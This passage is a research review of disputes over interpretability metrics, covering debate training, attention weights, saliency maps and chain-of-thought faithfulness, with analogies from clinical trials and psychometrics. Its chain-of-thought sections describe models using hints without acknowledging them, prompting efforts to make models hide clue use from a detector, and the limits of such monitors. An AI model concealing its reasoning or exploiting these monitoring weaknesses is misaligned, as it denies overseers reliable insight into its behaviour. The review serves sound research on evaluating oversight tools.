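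Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way language models learn, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The prover's behaviour barely changed during training, and many of its smaller claims had little to do with the original one. The main run also updated the prover only about 20 times. The experiment shows that these models couldn't play the game, and it gives little evidence about what capable players would learn from it.

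A side experiment at Google DeepMind is more worrying. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the answer key while keeping Alice fixed. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Recognising the truth was therefore easier to learn than convincing this judge of it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its verdict.

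In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (November 2026) study mathematically how debaters learn a judge's standards from its verdicts. Earlier theory mostly concerns which strategy wins when the debaters already know those standards. In each round, the debaters receive a new question, one of them proposes an answer, they exchange arguments, and they learn only the judge's decision. Lechner and colleagues count how often the proposed answer is false.

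Lechner and colleagues prove that in some cases opposing debaters can't learn the true answers, while cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes. An opponent who wants to win has no reason to choose arguments that would help the proposer learn. But relying on cooperation is risky, because the theory assumes that both debaters want to find the truth, and developers who could count on that would have much less need for debate.

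They also show that a few wrong verdicts can add many mistakes. In some problems, the best learner makes only *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but if the judge errs in *k* rounds, every learner's mistakes grow at least in proportion to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answer after each guess, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes plus a smaller term.

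These theorems show that hard cases exist, but not that they are common. Alice improved even though Google DeepMind's judge was often wrong. Developers can't infer from this success on mathematics whether an open-ended research question would be one of the hard cases, and they would have no answer key to check against.

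## How have other disputes over interpretability metrics turned out?

The disputes over sparse autoencoders, truth probes and debate are still open. Two older disputes, about attention weights and saliency maps, have had time to settle, and a newer one, about the written reasoning of language models, has already gone through several rounds. In all three, defenders answered a bad result by criticizing the test. They never re-established all the original claims for the method, but they did show that the bad result meant less than it seemed to.

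### Attention weights

Attention lets a network give some words more weight than others. In the text classifiers at issue, the network computes a vector *h*ₜ for the word at each position *t*, and an attention module gives that position a weight αₜ. The weights add up to one, and the classifier bases its prediction on the weighted average

Σ αₜ*h*ₜ.

Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap and read it as an explanation. If "waste" had the largest weight in a negative film review, they took that word to be responsible for the verdict.

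Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first compared attention weights with other measures of importance, such as how much the prediction changes when a word is left out. For networks that read text in sequence, their rank correlation with these measures averaged about 0.3 on film reviews and no more than 0.14 on newsgroup posts.

They then changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. In one test they shuffled the weights at random. In another they searched, separately for each text, for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. They often found almost completely different weights. For one film review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed the same. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words strongly indicate the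 diagnosis and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, using parameters it learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights freely for each text, so they hadn't shown that any model would produce them. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, which the classifier reduces to one number, so many different weights can easily produce the same number. Jain and Wallace had warned that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the attention module.

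Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four other tests:

- **Equal weights.** They gave every word the same weight. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. If a model hardly needs attention, changing the weights can't reveal much, so they dropped the two news datasets.
- **Random seeds.** They trained eight models from different starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. For patients without diabetes the weights varied a lot anyway, which makes the alternatives found there less impressive.
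- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole second model to make the same predictions as the first with different attention.
- **Guiding a simpler model.** They gave the weights to a model that looks at each word in isolation and measured how well it classified.

Attention did badly against the trained adversary. On all four remaining datasets, a model with quite different attention classified about as well as the original, although the differences in attention were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. Attention did much better in the guiding test, for which the table gives F1 scores.

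| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were clearly more useful than the adversary's on three of the four datasets. But this test shows that the weights pick out words that are informative about the answer, not that the original model relied on them. The diabetes comparison is also a little unfair to the adversary, because the version used there had an F1 of only 0.690 on its own task.

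Later work also disputed Wiegreffe and Pinter's test. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objected that the adversary had to copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, which would push its attention towards the original's. The adversary may therefore have had too little freedom in this test, after possibly having too much in Jain and Wallace's. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) couldn't get the trained adversary to work on question answering or inference, so its success may be limited to classification.

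Nobody has settled the dispute over attention, but researchers have become more cautious. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) illustrates the risk in a study of why models sometimes say a word they have been told not to say. In the hardest cases, models gave the forbidden word in the instruction almost the same attention when they failed (0.011) as when they succeeded (0.012). The study treats attention as a sign of where information is routed, not necessarily of what information the model uses.

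### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the classifier's score. *Guided backpropagation* works back through the network as the gradient calculation does, but discards negative values at each layer, which gives cleaner pictures.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that if a saliency map explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. The null baselines for sparse autoencoders follow similar reasoning. In one test, the researchers replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back. In another, they trained networks on shuffled labels. Gradient maps changed a lot, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly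 changed when the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had confounded the first test. If an image shows a handwritten digit on a blank background, a trained network should use the digit because nothing else is there, and a random network may respond mostly to the digit for the same reason. A good saliency method could then give similar maps for both networks, even though it depends on the weights. The task affects both what the trained network learns and which images researchers use to compare the maps, so they have to vary the task before they can blame the method.

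They therefore built tasks where the two maps ought to differ. In one task, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation each highlighted the espresso when applied to the trained network, but highlighted both objects when applied to a random one. An edge detector would have failed this test because it would mark both objects in both cases.

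But Yona and Greenfeld relied on judging example maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had shown to be risky. Yona and Greenfeld also acknowledged that a test both methods pass may be too weak to help choose between them. The task can't be the whole explanation, because in the original experiments the plain gradient changed on the same images where guided backpropagation did not.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, offered a reason for that difference, which is that the similarity measure rewards noise. Adebayo and colleagues had used several measures, including one called SSIM. For two maps *A* and *B* with the same average brightness, and leaving out a small constant, SSIM is

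2 cov(*A*, *B*) / (var(*A*) + var(*B*)).

An edge detector gives the same map whatever the network's weights are, so its similarity score is 1 and it fails the test. Adding fresh random noise to each map, with three times the variance of the map itself, leaves the covariance unchanged but quadruples the variances, so the score drops to 0.25. The edge detector then seems to depend on the weights, although it still does not. Earlier work had found that gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which would help gradient maps pass.

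Binder and colleagues also pointed out that randomising a network from the top leaves its lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass in an image, any faithful map should still show the grass as unimportant. Some networks have connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. Randomising one layer of such a network left its outputs strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map shouldn't have changed much.

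They instead used occlusion, which means blurring the regions a map ranks highest and measuring how far the network's prediction falls. On 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient, the reverse of the original ranking. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which had also done poorly under randomisation, clearly outperformed the plain gradient too.

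Five of the six researchers had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had an interest in the result. But the same five had published a similar occlusion test in 2017, a year before the randomisation results, so they hadn't invented the new metric to defend their method. They admit that occlusion is imperfect, since a partly blurred photograph is unlike anything the network was trained on. An edge detector might do fairly well on the occlusion test, because objects tend to have more edges than backgrounds, so it would have been a useful null baseline.

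Binder and colleagues recommend keeping randomisation as a pass-or-fail check but not using it to rank methods. The original test is still used. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, repeats the test's negative result for guided backpropagation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new method and took low similarity as a sign that its maps show what the model sees. If Binder and colleagues are right, low similarity alone is weak evidence for that, because noise could also produce it.

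### Hints missing from the chain of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and people often treat it as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought regarded them as a way to make models interpretable.

To test this, researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They then calculate

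(answers that switched to the hint and credited it) / (all answers that switched to the hint).

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this study, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models trained to exploit hints mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

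METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied in August 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. Its first complaint was that a model can switch to the right answer by luck. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 multiple-choice questions twice, with no hints either time. The model got 52 wrong at first, and 16 of those right on the second attempt. In a hint experiment, those 16 could have counted as unacknowledged use of a hint. (Anthropic's later work corrected for guessing, though METR doubted that the correction covered a model that had ruled out some of the options.)

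METR's other complaint was that the hints were too easy. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect its reasoning to mention the hint. Planning sabotage is more complicated, and a model would probably have to write some of it out. METR therefore asked whether the reasoning is informative enough to reveal what a model is doing, even if it is incomplete.

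For the new test, METR collected 199 hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are difficult to guess, and used only those a model had failed ten times out of ten. It wrote 131 clues, some of which gave the answer directly, while others required a calculation. When a model then got a problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue. METR scored the results in three ways:

- **Strict faithfulness** requires the model to mention the clue. Models often failed this, even on complex clues.
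- **Relaxed faithfulness** requires the model either to mention the clue or to show every major step in working it out. Among 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three plausible failures.
- **Detection** requires another model to tell from the problem, the reasoning and the answer whether the first model had used a clue. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs with clues and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without. It caught about 99% even when the clue was trivial.

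Expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make models hide their use of clues. One prompt told the model to talk like a caveman and feel the answer in the stars. Such prompts made the reasoning less faithful on easy clues, but the reasoning looked so odd that it didn't evade detection.

These results only partly answer the original study. By the strict standard, which is close to Anthropic's, the models still did badly. The detection rates may also overstate how well the detector works. METR had told the models to use the clues, and the problems in the runs with clues were harder than those in the runs without, so the detector might sometimes have flagged a run because an honest solution was unlikely. A detector that flags 3.8% of innocent runs is also of limited use for finding rare behaviour. If one run in 1,000 involved the behaviour, only about one in 40 flagged runs would be a real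 case.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raised a different objection: an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. The hint metric labelled at least 80% of the chains of thought from their small models unfaithful. When they replaced the reasoning in those chains of thought with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings. This shows that the reasoning affected those answers, but not that it revealed why the model gave them.

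They also sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, that chance reached almost 0.9 for one model with 16 samples, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, extra samples made little difference. The result for the professor's hint supports their view that some omissions come from the brevity of a single explanation. It is less useful to someone monitoring a model, who usually sees only one chain of thought. If each sample had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples would be 0.89.

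There is also no settled alternative to the hint metric. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested a standard metric based on how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. On one dataset, the metric tended to rate hint-driven reasoning as more faithful than genuine reasoning. It scored 0.389 and 0.251 for two models, where 0.5 would be chance. However, the genuine examples came from problems the models could already solve, so their answers would naturally depend less on the reasoning.

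### The chain-of-thought dispute in 2026

Researchers still use the hint metric, sometimes in an improved form. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions to reduce lucky guesses, and gives hints towards wrong answers on questions the model had answered correctly without help. Young kept multiple-choice questions and the six kinds of hint, and tested 12 open-weight models. Their acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the low scores from 2025 don't apply to reasoning models in general. The rates also depend on the scoring procedure, as three ways of judging the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

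Omissions can still be a warning sign. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model trained on arithmetic with hints by ordinary reinforcement learning increasingly followed wrong hints but rarely mentioned them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) challenges METR's more limited hope that monitoring will work when a model needs its written reasoning.

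In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that neither faithfulness nor monitorability is sufficient evidence for the other. In one experiment, models analysed code for security flaws. Deleting a probe's direction from one model's activations changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the activations behind a stated reasoning step affected the answer. Yet a jury of language models given the code, the reasoning and a reference answer graded only 42% of that model's analyses correctly, below the 53% it would have scored by always giving the most common grade.

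In their other experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing. The same baseline would be useful for METR's detector.

Developers haven't agreed on a metric either. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found in November that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish some results but measure and report them differently.

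### What the better replies had in common

The most convincing replies showed a flaw in the old test. METR counted how often a model switched to the right answer with no hint at all, and Binder and colleagues proved that pure noise gets an excellent similarity score. Anyone who liked the original results would still have to accept these findings. Wiegreffe and Pinter's remark that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, is weaker support than these findings and easier to dismiss than their experiment with equal weights, because it depends on what one means by "explanation".

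The better replies also proposed tests that the method could fail, and sometimes it did. Attention failed the trained-adversary test on four datasets, which makes its success in the guiding test more believable. Zaman and Srivastava's extra samples helped with one kind of hint but not with two others. If they had helped equally with all three, the measure might have been too easy to satisfy. Yona and Greenfeld's reply is less informative. Their task could have exposed a method that ignores the network, but both methods they tried passed. This result removed a reason to reject guided backpropagation but gave no reason to prefer it.

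A reply can meet both conditions and still answer a different question from the original study, as METR acknowledged its own did. METR's results are encouraging for catching a model that uses a forbidden shortcut, but much less useful for learning everything that influenced an answer from the chain of thought.

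## What separates a warranted change of metric from moving the goalposts?

Researchers often have good reasons to change a metric, and they often think of those reasons only after a bad result. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that the objection is wrong. METR published its complaints about the hint experiments after models had scored badly on them, yet anyone can check its evidence. *Goalpost moving* means changing the metric because of the result, without a reason that would have held had the result been good. Readers can't observe motives, but they can look for evidence on these questions:

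- Would the defender have raised the same objection to a good result?
- Has anyone shown the old metric's flaw independently, for example with a null baseline or a case where researchers know the truth?
- Was the new target part of the method's stated purpose beforehand?
- Has the defender also rescored rival methods and the method's own earlier successes?
- Can the method fail on the new metric?
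- Does the defender openly give up the claim that the old result counted against?

A sound change of metric can still get a bad answer to one of these questions, so the answers are better treated as evidence than as pass-or-fail requirements. Medical researchers and psychologists have argued about such changes for decades, and their experience shows why the questions matter and where they mislead.

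### How easily luck supplies a better metric

A defender with several metrics to choose from has several chances to be lucky. Suppose a method is no better than its baseline, and a statistical test on any one metric has a 5% chance of wrongly favouring it. With eight independent metrics, the chance of at least one favourable result is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34.

Two models, two layers and two ways of averaging already give eight scores. Those scores wouldn't be independent, however, and correlated metrics offer fewer separate chances. The table shows how much this matters if the scores are normally distributed and every pair of metrics has the same correlation.

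| Correlation between metrics | Chance of at least one favourable result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 1 | 5% |

Metrics computed from the same activations or the same debates are usually correlated, so the chance that at least one of eight looks good by luck is probably lower than the 34% expected if they were independent. The correlation also makes good scores on several of them weaker evidence than good scores on the same number of independent metrics.

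A defender who reports how many metrics they tried can correct for the search. With eight independent metrics, a threshold of about 0.64% for each brings the overall chance of a false positive back to 5%. Readers seldom know how many metrics someone tried, though, so testing the chosen metric again on new data is often simpler. A worthless method has a 34% chance of looking good on at least one of eight metrics, but only about a 1.7% chance of also looking good on that metric in the new data.

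### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Clinical trials measure many outcomes, so researchers could pick whichever one makes the treatment look best. To prevent this, they are supposed to name their outcomes in a public registry before the trial starts, a practice called *preregistration*. The primary outcome is the main one they will use to judge the treatment.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether published trials kept to this. They took every trial published over six weeks in late 2015 by five leading medical journals, all listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. They compared each report's outcomes with those in a protocol dated before the trial began, or in the registry if no such protocol was public. A changed outcome counted as correct if the report declared the change.

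Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction. The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 new outcomes without declaring them. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Both said they lacked the space to report all planned outcomes, although trial reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine* added an average of 2.9 undeclared outcomes and those in *JAMA* added 4.1.

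The project recorded undeclared changes whatever their cause, so these counts don't show that 58 teams were seeking better results. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite does give some evidence of bias. In the eight studies that examined this, switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in half the trials.

In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 of the research teams. Some said they had not wanted to manipulate their findings, or that the changes made no difference to the main result. The first reply may well be true, but readers cannot check it.

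Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, proposes asking what people knew when they changed an outcome, instead of what they intended. Trialists may have good grounds for the change if they decide on it independently of the trial's own data. Evans therefore asks where the reason for the change came from, whether anyone had looked at interim results, and whether the people who made the decision knew those results.

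A trial of the drug remdesivir for COVID-19 does well on these questions. The trial began in February 2020 with patients' condition on day 15 as its primary outcome, according to *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* (Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues, 2025). In April, data from outside the trial suggested that the illness could last longer than expected, so the researchers switched to patients' recovery time. They kept the old measure as a secondary outcome, which let readers see the results on both. By contrast, *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* describes a leukaemia trial that changed its primary outcome because of a response rate seen in the trial itself.

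Researchers can also allow for the extra chance of a positive result that a new outcome gives them. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* uses a trial of the heart drug carvedilol as an example of a properly reported change. The trial's primary outcome was originally death, but a monitoring board noticed during a masked analysis that fewer patients than expected were dying in the trial as a whole. The researchers added a second primary outcome, which combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart problems. They split the usual 5% significance threshold between the two, with 4.5% for the combined outcome and 0.5% for deaths alone.

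People who dispute a published interpretability result have usually seen it, so they can't judge the metric without knowing the outcome. The best substitute for a blind judgment is an objection that someone recorded before the result, or raised against a result they liked. Gao and colleagues described the weakness of reconstruction scores before the negative tests of sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues changed their scoring after a good result, and the change made the method look worse.

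Often there is no such record, so we can only guess whether the defender would have objected to a good result. People look harder for mistakes in results that disappoint them, but the mistakes they find can be real, so a reason found late should still be judged by the evidence for it. The good score on the replacement metric deserves more suspicion, because the defender may have searched for a metric that gave one.

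### The limits of preregistration

A registered plan is useful only if it is precise. In Evans's example, a trial names "CD4 count", a measure of immune cells, as its outcome. This could mean the count after 24 weeks, the change since the start, whether the count doubled, or whether it rose by at least 50 cells. A researcher could try all four and report the one with the best result.

Debate has a similar problem. Its original aim was to give AI systems an incentive to be honest. That aim doesn't settle whether to average the incentive over questions or look at the worst case, or whether to calculate it from log scores or Brier scores. An early statement of purpose supports changing the target much more than it supports any particular metric for that target.

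Plans can also conflict with each other or not be public. Goldacre and colleagues found one trial with three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* criticises a heart-disease trial that broadened its primary outcome in January 2018, eleven months before its expected end. The 2012 protocol had allowed an independent panel to do this if fewer patients than expected had the original outcome, but the registry didn't publish the full protocol until the month after the change.

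Sticking rigidly to a plan has drawbacks too. Evans describes a trial of aspirin in which the monitoring committee recommended stopping because the drug seemed unlikely to reduce total deaths, the primary outcome. By then there was evidence that it prevented heart attacks, but the US Food and Drug Administration didn't approve it for that purpose because heart attacks weren't the planned primary outcome. The evidence still had value even though the researchers had chosen the wrong primary outcome, but it needed to be treated with more caution than a planned result.

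For large trials, Evans suggests a compromise in which researchers use the first part of the data to choose an outcome and test it only on data collected later. Interpretability researchers could do the same when they discover an unexpected use for a method. Even Goldacre and colleagues disclosed adding two outcomes at the end of their own project.

### When a metric really is wrong

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors hoped that drugs which suppressed the extra beats would save lives. The extra beats served as a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. But as the *Preliminary report* (1989) on the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) pointed out, nobody knew whether treatment reduced the risk of death.

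CAST enrolled patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs had already done well on the old metric. The researchers then randomly assigned patients to continue on a drug or take a placebo. In the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of 755 patients taking them (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo (3.5%) (Journal Watch, 1991).

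This is about as clear as a warranted change of metric can be. Survival had always been the purpose of treatment, the researchers measured it directly, and the drugs could have passed the test. The old metric's failure also didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the drugs.

Doctors have found other surrogates misleading. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (2025) mentions that fluoride treatment made bones denser but led to more fractures. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* summarises international guidance for validating a surrogate, which requires a plausible biological link to the outcome, evidence that the surrogate predicts the outcome, and trials showing that treatments have corresponding effects on both. Extra heartbeats met the first two requirements as a surrogate for sudden death, but suppressing them didn't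 prevent it.

The same standard is useful for proxy metrics in interpretability. Improving a method's reconstruction score has to make the method more useful, and a correlation between the two is not enough. Kantamneni and colleagues came close to testing this by comparing eight sparse autoencoder designs, but they judged usefulness by probing, which is another proxy, so their result is weaker evidence than a count of deaths.

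A surrogate can also miss a real benefit. In chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, white blood cells can't make enough superoxide, a chemical they need to kill microbes. *Primary Immunodeficiency Diseases* recounts that doctors became interested in interferon gamma as a treatment because it increased superoxide production in laboratory cells. A randomised trial then showed a clear reduction in severe infections. Yet according to *Chronic Granulomatous Disease; fundamental stages in our understanding of CGD*, the benefit in the vast majority of patients doesn't seem to come from making more superoxide. Doctors who judged the treatment by patients' superoxide levels might have rejected a drug that worked.

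Someone defending a method against a bad score needs a case like interferon gamma, where the metric failed to show a real benefit. CAST's surrogate made harmful drugs look good, and a flaw of that kind is no reason to dismiss a bad score.

Interpretability researchers usually have no equivalent of deaths or infections to count, so null baselines and artificial data with known features are especially important to them. For example, Chanin's shuffled sparse autoencoders show that probing scores don't depend on the decoder's directions, and this evidence holds regardless of one's opinion of sparse autoencoders. Such evidence can mislead if the artificial case differs from real networks in an important way. It can also reveal a real flaw in the metric that had little to do with the disputed result.

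### Construct validity since 1955

Psychologists face a harder version of this problem because they can't observe traits such as anxiety at all. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association was working out what researchers should check before publishing a psychological test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which explains how to validate a test when there is no adequate outcome to compare it with.

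They proposed checking the test against a network of predictions. If a questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, people with high scores should seem tense to their friends and do worse at mental tasks after an electric shock. The scores should have little to do with social class. No single prediction defines anxiety, but together they make other explanations of the scores less plausible.

When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the trait, the theory of the trait may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor one. Cronbach and Meehl let researchers choose which explanation to pursue, so they didn't regard disputing the test as cheating. But they required "a fresh body of data" for any new scoring method or revised theory, since otherwise researchers could fit their explanation to the peculiarities of the first sample.

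The history of the thermometer shows how a new metric can rightly replace the one that first justified it. People first trusted the expansion of mercury as a measure of temperature because it roughly matched how hot things felt. They then found that observers agreed well about thermometer readings, and that melting points varied little when measured this way. Later, physicists developed a theory that explained why mercury expands with heat. By then, if a hand and a thermometer disagreed, people had reason to distrust the hand. None of the metrics in the disputes over sparse autoencoders, truth probes or debate has nearly that much support.

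Psychologists have often used the term "construct validity" without following the advice that came with it. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that, as a result, the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Researchers who test language models have the same problem. Bean and colleagues found in a 2025 review that 78.2% of benchmark papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) has since applied convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks.

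Contested definitions can make a dispute over metrics impossible to settle by experiment. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. Researchers who disagree about whether a model "knows" something it never uses will disagree about truth probes in the same way. They have to say what they mean by "know" before they can tell whether accuracy or causal intervention is the better metric.

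### Can the method lose on the new metric?

Someone who defends a method by changing the metric should also use the new metric to rescore rival methods and the method's own earlier successes. People who switched from touch to thermometers had to measure everything again, because a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. Someone who rejects accuracy as a measure of truth probes, for example, can no longer rely on the high accuracy of a favourite probe.

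Rescoring rival methods on the new metric isn't always possible or fair. Prompting, the best steering method in *AxBench*, has no direction in the activations to delete, so a metric that requires one would exclude it. Some rivals were designed for a different purpose and may score badly on the new metric without being worse at their own task. The defender should then say that the methods do different things and not claim a win.

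The method must also be able to fail on the new metric. *Heads I win, tails you lose?* quotes the philosopher Karl Popper on the 1919 test of Einstein's theory of gravity. If astronomers had found that starlight definitely didn't bend near the sun, the theory would have been refuted. Popper contrasted this with psychological theories that could explain any human behaviour, so no observation could count against them.

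A test can look risky and still be almost impossible to fail. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), Meehl points out that nearly everything in psychology is slightly correlated with everything else. In a sample of thousands of people, all but 43 of the 550 items on a well-known personality questionnaire showed a significant difference between men and women. A theory that predicts only some difference between the sexes would therefore pass on almost any item. Similarly, with enough prompts, adding almost any direction to a model's activations may have a statistically significant effect on its output. A significant effect is therefore a very weak standard for a truth probe, and the defender should have to show that the probe beats random directions or a simpler method by a stated amount.

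Precise predictions are more impressive when they come true. Meehl compares a weather theory that predicts rain sometime next April with one that correctly predicts which five days it will rain. A defender could similarly state beforehand how large an effect to expect and what score would count as failure. They could also check the new metric against a null baseline. A method can still fail a demanding test because researchers ran the test badly, but they can fix the procedure and repeat it.

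### Giving up the lost claim

Changing the metric can let people avoid admitting that a claim has failed. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, complained that theories in the softer areas of psychology are rarely confirmed or refuted, and that people just lose interest in them. The same can happen to a claim about an AI method if its defenders switch to a different benefit without saying whether the method provided the original one.

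The drug flecainide is a better model. After CAST, it carried a prominent warning against use in patients with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart. Doctors kept using it for some patients whose irregular rhythms began above the heart's lower chambers. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* supports this narrower use by comparing 236 such patients who took flecainide with 154 patients from a research clinic. Survival over six years didn't differ significantly between the groups. The groups were small and not randomised, so this is much weaker evidence than CAST. But it is clear which claim doctors had given up and which they still had to defend.

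Defenders don't have to give up a claim after every bad result. Rubin (2025) explains that, on the philosopher Imre Lakatos's approach, a failed replication doesn't logically refute a theory, and researchers may set the failure aside for a time. Meehl (1990) says this is reasonable only if the theory has "money in the bank", meaning that it has already predicted things that would otherwise have been strange coincidences. Further adjustments should also lead to new predictions that turn out to be right.

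By that standard, a defender of a new interpretability method has less room to explain away bad results than a defender of a well-tested physical theory. But new methods have had few chances to build a track record, so applying the standard strictly would rule out some good ones. A reasonable compromise is to call the original claim unsupported for now and say what result would support it.

### When critics raise the bar

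Critics can also move the goalposts, by demanding a harder test each time a method passes one. If a good method passes each of eight independent tests 90% of the time, its chance of passing all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so a critic who applies all eight has a 57% chance of finding at least one failure. That chance is lower if the tests are correlated, but in either case the critic should report the passes along with the failure.

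It can be right to demand a stricter test after a success. CAST was right to do this, by measuring deaths, for drugs that had succeeded at suppressing extra heartbeats. Its researchers had a reason to doubt the surrogate before they saw the deaths, and they chose a test that the drugs could have passed. A critic who rejects a success in interpretability should meet the same two conditions and name in advance a result that would be good enough.

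Critics of a metric also have to reassess the results they like by the same standard. Someone who dismisses a positive result for debate because the judge could have answered most of the questions alone should give little weight to negative results on equally easy questions. A critic who attributes a high interpretability score to noise has to consider whether noise could also explain a low one.

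Critics may claim more than a sound negative result shows. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors extended CAST's findings from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence about those patients. Similarly, a truth probe that fails on role-played lies may still work on simple factual statements, and a sparse autoencoder that is a poor detector may still be useful for generating hypotheses. Critics and defenders both have to test those uses before rejecting or recommending them.

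The two sides don't always carry the same burden of proof, however. Cronbach and Meehl held that for practical use, the burden of proof is on the test, and that people shouldn't base final decisions on it until the evidence is in. A company that wants to rely on a truth probe to catch a deceptive AI should therefore expect critics to demand more evidence than they would for a research tool. Critics can reasonably demand more even after the probe has passed every earlier test, provided the new demand concerns how the company plans to use it.
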